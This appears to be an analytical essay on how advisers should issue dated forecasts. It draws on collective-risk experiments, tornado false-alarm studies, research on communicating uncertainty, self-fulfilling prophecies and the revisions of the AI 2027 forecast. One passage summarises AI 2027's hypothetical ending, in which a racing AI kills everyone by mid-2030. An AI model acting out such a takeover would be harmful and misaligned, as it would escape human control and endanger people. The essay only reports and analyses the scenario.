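Real governments meet repeatedly and can see what the others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore used a ten-round game, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40. When players knew that their group had to raise $120, groups had an average 90% chance of averting dangerous climate change in the game. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, the average chance was 42%. Uncertainty still reduced the groups' chances, but much less than in the one-round game.

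In two further versions, the players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help; the chance of escaping was 38%. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 42% could have been luck. A group in the last version would have been completely safe if each player had given $22, but only two of the ten raised that much.

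The players in these games are unsure how much they need to do, rather than when the danger will arrive. The results still matter to an adviser who hopes a better forecast will bring governments together, because a forecaster might work for years to halve the range of an estimate and find that everyone still has the same reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that governments could change the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, does this by restricting trade.

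### Games that could end at any time

Another version of the game makes the deadline uncertain. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) divided students in Brussels into 41 groups of six. Each player had 40 units of money and could give 0, 2 or 4 units in each round. A group that had not raised 120 units by the end had a 90% chance of losing everything its members had left.

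For 12 groups, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. For 14 groups, it lasted at least eight rounds and then had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round. For the remaining 15, it lasted at least six rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. All players knew the average length was ten rounds.

The players who did not know the end date gave more in the first five rounds, and those who were most uncertain gave the most. This conflicts with the campaigner's view that people need a date before they will act. A fixed date can encourage delay, because people can wait until it is close before contributing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) describes simulations in which players put off giving for as long as they could.

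Starting earlier did not make the groups more successful. More than 65% of the groups with a fixed end reached the target, and the groups with a little uncertainty about the end did about as well, but those with more uncertainty did worse. One reason may be that they had to finish earlier to be sure of success. A group needed to give 12 units a round if it had ten rounds, 15 if it could count on only eight, and 20 if it could count on only six. Six players could give at most 24 units a round.

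The average game length was also a poor guide for planning payments. A group that spread its payments evenly over ten rounds would have run out of time in 56% of the games with a little uncertainty and 59% of those with more. A minister who plans to be ready by a forecast's average date can run out of time in the same way.

Uncertainty also led fewer players to give exactly half their money, which was the fair share, and more to give either a lot or very little. In the successful groups, players tended to give more after the others had given more. So a country that prepares early for an uncertain date may encourage others to follow, but some will probably let it pay for them.

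The players in these games were students competing for small sums, not governments, and the games leave out some of the hardest parts of the minister's problem. The players knew that the danger was real and usually knew the odds. In the experiment reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know even the probabilities, which is closer to what the minister faces with AI. No one in these games issued a forecast that could turn out wrong, so evidence about what happens to people who give warnings has to come from other research.

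### What false alarms cost

In laboratory studies of false alarms, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. But someone can feel less afraid and still take shelter, so it helps to look at what people do when the danger is real.

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. When an area's rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado there killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings. The weather service therefore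 could not expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if doing so also meant more false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Later researchers asked people directly and got conflicting answers. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had recently received warnings. A county's actual share of false alarms helped predict whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People who had learned to distrust the warnings would probably have noticed the false ones, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

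Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, nearly all the counties had poor records. The average share of false alarms was about 87%, and roughly 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. With so few reliable counties, the study may have missed a real effect.

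In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn report a laboratory experiment in which volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Decisions were worse when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, because volunteers then followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This result is the most useful for an adviser, because stating a probability is easier than eliminating false alarms.

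A missed date for AI differs from a false tornado warning in ways that could make it either more or less damaging. Tornadoes do strike after some warnings, which reminds people why the warnings exist, but a forecaster of transformative AI may miss several dates before getting one right. Many residents also never learn that a tornado warning was false, because, as Trainor and colleagues point out, the weather service doesn't announce it, whereas everybody can see when a forecast year such as 2030 has ended. On the other hand, people hear tornado warnings often and may tire of them, while they might hear a serious forecast about AI only once every few years.

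### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The adviser's draft protects against a missed date by giving probabilities, but this could make her seem less competent from the start. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested for this effect in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one text, an official report put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read only that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

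The pooled results compare each version with one that mentioned no uncertainty. The effects are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore barely reduced trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it noticeably. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers see the number as less certain. Readers may likewise take an adviser's "around 2030" to mean "2030".

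The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. They found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in the source.

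Earlier studies of environmental health risks were less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one in which about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% did not think the government was telling the truth. Across several of these studies, however, more people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence than as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

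The unemployment and COVID-19 experiments used only numbers about the present, and their ranges were far narrower than Kokotajlo's. Doubling the width of the range made little difference to van der Bles and colleagues' readers, but the same may not be true of a range of more than twenty years. The experiments also measured trust immediately, before readers could learn whether the figure was right. They support giving the minister numbers instead of a vague caution, but they cannot show whether she would trust the adviser more in 2031.

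### The twelve-year climate deadline

Climate campaigners have already tried the sharper kind of date. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The report found that to do this with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Since 2030 was twelve years away, newspapers and campaigners announced that the world had twelve years left to prevent a catastrophe.

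The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate, and the harm to grow gradually with the temperature. It did not predict a catastrophe in 2030, but the slogan made a date for cutting emissions sound like the date of a disaster.

Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues criticised the use of a climate deadline in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They feared that if the deadline passed without an obvious disaster, some people might decide that scientists had raised a false alarm, while others might conclude that it was too late to act. A sense of emergency could also push governments towards risky measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They wanted the IPCC to publicly challenge the deadline.

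There is still a good case for giving a deadline. The IPCC estimated that the world could emit about 580 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that leaves about 14 and 10 years. A date calculated from a known supply and a known rate of use is informative, as it would be for a region's groundwater. Governments can also measure one another against a deadline. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a ten-round game in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle. Contributions rose towards that target and fell sharply afterwards, but the groups were still modestly more likely to reach the final target.

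It is harder to say whether the "twelve years" deadline worked. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2018, so the deadline did not produce the cuts it called for, but nobody knows what governments would have done without it. The damage to scientists' credibility may not become clear until after 2030.

The minister's adviser can avoid part of the problem by giving a date for the decision rather than for the change. The forecast "AI will take over office work in 2032" will look wrong in 2033 if it hasn't happened. The adviser could instead say, "If we want a retraining system by 2032, we have to start building it in 2027." That depends only on the system taking five years to build, so it would still be true if AI hadn't taken over office work by 2032, although the minister might then wonder whether she had needed the system so soon.

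### A model of repeated warnings

A model with invented numbers can illustrate how urgency and credibility trade off over time. Suppose a disaster has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, and an adviser can warn the public in one of two ways until it happens.

The dated warning names the coming year. Everybody responds the first time, but each year without the disaster reduces the response by 20%, so it falls to 80%, then 64%, then about 51%. For the undated warning, 60% of people respond every year. Expected protection is the chance that the disaster happens within a given period, multiplied by the share of people who are prepared when it does.

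The chance that the disaster comes in year k is 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1), and the response to the dated warning that year is 0.8^(k−1). Multiplying these and adding up the first n years gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.72^n) / 0.28. The same sum for the undated warning is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^n).

| Period | Dated warning | Undated warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 years | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 7 years | 0.32 | 0.31 |
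| 8 years | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 years | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The undated warning already gets a better response than the dated one in the fourth year, but its total response doesn't catch up until the eighth. After that, the dated warning adds almost nothing to its total because hardly anyone is still listening.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

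| Change to the model | Undated warning leads from |
|---|---|
| None | Year 8 |
| Each miss costs 10% of the response | Year 19 |
| Each miss costs 40% | Year 4 |
| Undated warning gets a 40% response | Year 22 |
| Undated warning gets an 80% response | Year 4 |
| Undated response also fades, by 5% a year | Year 12 |
| Hazard rate is 30% a year | Never |

The result depends heavily on how much each miss reduces later response and how much extra response a date attracts, and the research leaves both uncertain. If Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms hardly affect behaviour, the loss from a miss could be close to zero, and the dated warning would stay ahead for a very long time. If Menon and Zhang's participants are typical, naming a near year attracts little extra response. A dated warning that attracts no extra response and loses some after every miss does worse than an undated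 one from the second year onwards.

The hazard rate determines how often the dated warning is wrong. At 30% a year, the disaster will probably happen before people stop listening. At 10%, there is a 90% chance that the disaster won't happen in the year the adviser names, so an honest forecaster who names a year would also give the probability.

The cost of responding does not affect the comparison, although under the cost-loss rule it decides whether either warning is worth heeding.

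The adviser could also warn of about a 40% chance of disaster within five years, and renew the warning only when those five years are over. Suppose 70% of people respond at first, and the response drops by 20% after five years without a disaster. Expected protection is then 0.29 over five years, the same as with the dated warning, and 0.42 over ten years, better than with either alternative. The 70% is another guess, but over ten years this warning would give more protection than the undated one if the initial response were above about 65%.

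The model also suggests why people who want the same precautions may disagree about dates. A campaign group with funding for five years would do better to name the coming year every time. If the disaster hasn't happened after five years, and listeners don't distinguish between the people who warn them, the next group will start with a response of only 33%. Some readers of *AI 2027* worry that its date will weaken the response to other people's warnings about AI in this way. A government department that expects to give warnings for decades has a much stronger reason to protect its credibility, and to object when somebody else damages it.

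## Allowing for the forecast's effect on events

In the model of repeated warnings, the disaster was equally likely whichever warning the adviser chose. That is right for a tornado, because no forecast can change its path. But if the minister hears that AI will take over office work by 2032, she may restrict its development, and a company that hears the same date may spend more to develop such AI first. Either response changes the chance that the date is right, so the adviser has to consider these responses before publishing.

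### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton named one version of this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which imagines a sound American bank in 1932. One Wednesday, a rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and soon the bank really can't pay.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent causes a run, and the bank fails. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would only have made it fail sooner. The two cases look the same from the outside, and in both, whoever started the rumour can point to the failure as proof.

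Sometimes people can test whether a belief brought about the outcome it predicted by changing the belief and watching what happens. Merton's example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that these workers broke strikes. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so thousands did take strikers' places. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Nobody can run that test on a forecast of a single event such as the arrival of transformative AI.

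A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed in forty days. They repent and God spares them, which angers Jonah. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument to Morgenstern's 1928 thesis. If farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant more of it and bring the price down. The forecaster could try to allow for the extra planting, but the farmers would then react to the revised forecast instead.

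### Finding a forecast that survives publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this series of revisions can end. Their model, described in Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), is a market in which suppliers' expectations depend on a published price forecast. If the published forecast is P, the resulting price is p = R(P), where the function R describes how the price responds to the forecast. A public forecast is correct if R(P) = P.

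Suppose an adviser privately thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will take over office work within ten years if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing one makes governments more cautious, and each percentage point in the published figure lowers the chance by 0.4 points. If P is the published figure, the chance after publication is R(P) = 0.6 − 0.4P. Publishing the private estimate of 60% would lower the chance to 36%, making the published figure 24 points too high. To find a figure that will still be correct after it is published, the adviser solves P = 0.6 − 0.4P, which gives P = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

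Such a forecast must exist if R is bounded and continuous. A probability is always bounded, because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. When the adviser publishes 0%, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and when the adviser publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the true chance at least once.

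Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year, and said he had learned of the problem from Hayek. Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also works for several numbers at once. An adviser could therefore, in principle, find a list of cumulative probabilities that would still be correct after publication.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and that they panic whenever a newspaper puts the chance at 50% or more. The newspaper would be correct if it published either 5% or 95%, but publishing 95% would probably cause a sound bank to fail.

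Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, if a good share of the audience are hermits, anyone who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. AI companies that spend more because they expect their rivals to do so would be trackers.

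### When the response jumps

The proofs don't apply if people's response changes suddenly when the forecast crosses some threshold. Suppose governments ban the largest AI training runs if the published chance is 50% or more, which cuts the true chance to 20%, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 80%. Then any forecast of 50% or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low, so no fixed forecast is correct.

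People create jumps like this whenever they use cut-offs. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level. The minister's cost-loss rule also creates a jump, because she buys a measure only when the forecast passes the threshold for that measure. But the jump affects the forecast only if the measure changes the chance of the event. Retraining office workers would reduce the harm from AI without delaying AI itself, so a forecast that led only to retraining would stay correct.

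Perdomo shows that a forecaster can deal with a jump by choosing at random between figures on either side of it. The adviser could toss a coin and publish either 49.9% or 50%. Publishing 49.9% leads to an 80% chance of the event, and publishing 50% leads to a 20% chance, so over many such forecasts the event would happen half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast. The forecasts would therefore look well calibrated to anyone who treated the two figures as the same, even though the event would happen four times as often after the lower figure.

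More generally, Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts without knowing R. It publishes forecasts, observes what happens and adjusts. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving that limit takes about four times as many. A school system can learn this way from thousands of students, but the minister's adviser has only one arrival of AI to forecast. The adviser would also struggle to justify choosing what to tell her by tossing a coin.

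Perdomo also warns that calibrated forecasts may be almost useless. In his example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than any published forecast up to 50%, and one point lower than any forecast above 50%. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure will be calibrated. But the event will happen about half the time, and the forecasts will explain none of the variation in whether it happens. Their average Brier score will be about 0.25, the worst possible in this example.

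A forecaster who always published 0% would do much better, with a Brier score of 0.01, because the event would happen only 1% of the time. If the event were a financial crisis, most people would prefer this forecaster, who is wrong by one percentage point, to the calibrated one. But publishing 100% would give the same score and make the crisis 99% likely, so a forecaster can't use the scores alone to decide which outcome is better.

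### What the adviser would have to know

The adviser needs to know R to publish 43% in the earlier example. Palacio-Vera objects that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If they respond only half as strongly as the adviser expects, R becomes 0.6 − 0.2P and the correct forecast is 50%. If the adviser had published 43%, the true chance would be 51%. If nobody took any notice of the forecast, the true chance would be 60%. Since a missed date may reduce people's trust, the adviser might have to estimate R again after every mistake.

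There may also be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of general exchange under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless the forecast used only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved. The 1954 proofs refute the claim that public forecasting must always fail, but they don't show that a correct public forecast exists for a real economy.

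The adviser can often ignore the problem when few people will act on the forecast. If each published percentage point lowers the chance by 0.04 points instead of 0.4, publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the chance from 60% to 57.6%. That error is much smaller than the disagreements among AI forecasters. The forecast's effect matters much more for a famous forecaster, or for a government that publishes an official date.

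### What a published date could do to AI

The same reasoning works for dates. Suppose AI would take over office work in 10 years if nobody published a forecast, and people react to any published date less than 20 years away. Their reaction moves the true date by 0.3 years for each year the forecast is under 20. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on who reacts.

| Reaction to a near date | Arrival if the adviser publishes "10 years" | Forecast that would come true |
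|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| Governments restrict AI | 13 years | 12.3 years |
| Companies race | 7 years | 5.7 years |
| Both, equally strongly | 10 years | 10 years |

An adviser who expected restrictions and published "12.3 years" would be off by almost five years if companies raced instead. So the adviser has to know the direction of the reaction as well as its size, and neither is well established for AI.

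Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people to AI and so may speed it up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. As a precedent for the effect on investment, they cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore later called such a trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

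Moore was well placed to judge his forecast's effect, but nobody can observe the same industry without the forecast, so it is hard to say how much it sped up progress. Moore's Law also gave companies a series of targets, whereas a forecast of AGI by 2032 gives an engineer no target for next year. Dated forecasts of smaller milestones might influence progress more as Moore's Law did. Sarma and colleagues do not measure the effect of forecasts on AI investment, so applying the precedent to AI is still conjecture.

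If forecasts attract investment, they make the evidence for early dates harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as one of the more robust signs of how AI timelines are changing, although they note that markets can be irrational. An early forecast might persuade investors to build data centres, and another forecaster might then cite those data centres as independent support for an early date. The extra computing power could bring AI closer, but counting the investors' confidence as separate evidence would partly count the first forecaster's opinion twice. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

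A published date might also speed up a race between companies or countries. Merton described how two governments that believe war is inevitable each arm in response to the other, until their expectation helps cause the war. Governments that expected a rival to develop transformative AI by 2030 could behave similarly, but this is an argument by analogy. Fear of a rival may also be enough to start a race without a date. Einstein's letter of 1939 helped persuade the American government to begin research on uranium, though it gave no date for a bomb.

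It is just as uncertain whether forecasting a near date would help prevent the change. A near date might persuade governments to restrict AI, and Sarma and colleagues think that popular narratives about timelines could provoke regulation with unintended effects. But in Menon and Zhang's survey experiment, nearer dates barely changed people's support for limits on automation. Ministers might react more strongly, but a very near date could even discourage them if they concluded that it was too late to prevent anything.

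### Naming the policy behind the date

The adviser can avoid much of this difficulty by forecasting what will happen under each policy. In the example with the jump, where no single figure was correct, the adviser could publish two: "an 80% chance if governments do not ban the largest training runs, and a 20% chance if they do." Both would be correct whatever governments decided, because the published figures would affect only which policy they chose.

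These forecasts are also more useful to the minister than a single figure that allows for everyone's reaction. Suppose she supports restrictions only if the chance of AI taking over office work would otherwise be above 50%. If she reads "43%", she may decide that restrictions are unnecessary. But the figure is that low only because the adviser expects governments to act. If all governments reasoned as she did, the chance would be 60%. To judge a restriction, she needs to know the chance both with and without it.

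Some forecasters already state such conditions, as the Ditlevsens did about emissions and Lifland and colleagues did about a deliberate slowdown. An adviser writing for a minister can be more specific. With invented dates, the forecast might read:

"If no major government limits training runs before 2030, there is an even chance that AI will do most office work by 2036. If the United States and China both limit them from 2028, there is an even chance that it will do so by about 2042."

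This does not remove every reaction to the forecast. Companies might hurry to finish large training runs before the 2028 limits began, so the adviser should include that possibility in the second forecast and say so. Only one of the conditions can come about, so it will be harder to judge a warning that led governments to prevent the event.

An adviser who fears a race might be tempted to publish a later date than they actually expect. If the minister believed it, she might put off a retraining system that takes five years to build. If she found out that the adviser had misled her, she would have no reason to trust the next forecast. A confidential briefing would limit the effect on companies without misleading her, but outside experts could not check the adviser's reasoning.

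It may be better to publish the honest date with a proposal that changes how people will want to react. A forecast that a bank is sound may not stop a run, because each depositor still worries about what the others will do. A government guarantee gives depositors much less reason to withdraw, even if others do. For AI, the equivalent might be an agreement that lets each government check whether the others are keeping to the same limits on training runs. A near date would then give governments less reason to race, if they trusted the checks.

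## Revising and judging a dated forecast

An adviser who publishes a date for transformative AI will probably revise it several times before anyone knows whether it was right. The minister has to decide whether the revisions show that the adviser is learning from evidence or only that the first date was a guess. *AI 2027* is a useful case because its dates, the reasons for changing them, and the debate with its critics are all public.

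### What the scenario said and what its authors believed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The American government draws the AI companies closer, China steals the leading American model, and an arms race begins. The scenario has two endings, one in which development slows down and one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

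*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess that aims for accuracy, but acknowledges that it is one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They knew a vaguer story would be more likely to come true.

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland lists his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

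| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The entries refer to different events, and the early ones are rough. Years later, Lifland inferred the 2018 median of 2070 from the 30% chance Kokotajlo had given that year that machines would match people by 2040. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median for a "point of no return", and in 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. His median moved about 40 years earlier between 2018 and November 2020, but part of that may come from comparing different questions.

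Lifland's median fell more slowly. In 2021 he assumed that people working on AI were biased towards early dates, and in 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests. In 2025, both men moved their dates later.

### How a most likely year became a "delay"

Newspapers reported the later dates in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. It contrasted the scenario's date for AI that can code by itself, 2027, with a new estimate in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

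The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had compared different kinds of figures. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year. The new dates came from a computer model with every uncertain quantity set to Lifland's median estimate, which the project's website displayed by default. Readers therefore mistook the gap between these figures for a change in Kokotajlo's opinion.

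Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can create a false delay. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution had a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030, so a reporter who quoted the mode one week and the median the next would announce a two-year delay in a forecast that had not changed.

The real delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and he had said in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. The project accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It added a note to the scenario's front page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and the medians were later.

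### Grading events against the story

In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September, which put progress about a month behind. It noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Early in 2026, a self-assessment of the scenario found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, counting from April 2025, the events predicted for mid-2027 would happen around the autumn of 2028. But the 65% was an average of measures that varied widely. Company revenues and valuations together had moved at about 80% of the predicted pace, while the speedup that AI gives to research on AI software, which matters most to the story, had moved at only 17%.

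Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the 17% was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. By that spring, revenues had passed the scenario's projections and valuations had roughly caught up with them, so a new average would have been higher.

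Their dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August their dates moved slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November, after a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though they would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario does not reach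 until five months later. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If a rival model had given it 30%, this result would multiply the odds in the rival's favour by more than seven. The forecasters acknowledged that their model had been wrong and tried to find out why, but reached no firm conclusion.

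The evidence is also weaker than an ordinary measurement. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report because it considered them commercially sensitive. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may differ, but the measure that seemed furthest behind the scenario in early 2026 put events ahead of it in November. Nobody observes this speedup directly, so some of that change may come from how it is estimated.

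The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had two objections to the November update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought the forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the AI companies were already reporting faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before METR's report, the system card for an Anthropic model had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, the November jump partly reflects the forecasters' slow response to earlier evidence.

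### The dispute over the model

About two months after *AI 2027* came out, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model behind its dates. The model relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is then

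4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI takes less than four years to become able to do tasks of any length, however short the tasks it can do at the start. One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for AI that could outdo human programmers was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

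The curve also reduces the effect of disagreements that ought to matter. Lifland thought AI would need a horizon of ten years to reach that level, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Measured in working hours, Lifland's requirement is about 80 times longer. That difference would add about 28 months to the forecast if every doubling took 4.5 months, but it adds less than 8 months on the accelerating curve.

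In their reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted several mistakes, including publicising a graph that did not represent the model's typical results. They paid titotal $500. They still defended the forecast. They had given the accelerating curve only a 45% chance of being right, and they thought that leaving out important factors for lack of data would be worse than estimating them by judgement. They called their model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better.

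Even the best available model can be too weak to support a date, so the reply does not settle the matter. One reader's complaint that the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand seems too harsh, because nobody could have found the 45-month limit in a hand-drawn graph. The criticism also had an effect. That July, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method: nobody knew what horizon would amount to automating coding, and people disagreed strongly about whether the curve should accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

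### The dispute over the title

Yudkowsky objected to the title rather than the model. He thought that putting "2027" on the cover drew attention but hurt credibility, and that people who had been more careful would also lose credibility when the year came. One of the scenario's authors replied that they would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and he accepted that his silence might have been a mistake. Kokotajlo has since said that, of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

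Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took the opposite view, arguing that people who believe a date is near should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and the forecasters can "stand corrected" if nothing happens. Another commenter doubted that the year in the title made much difference, reasoning that nobody will hold it against the authors if AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have served them no better if it hasn't.

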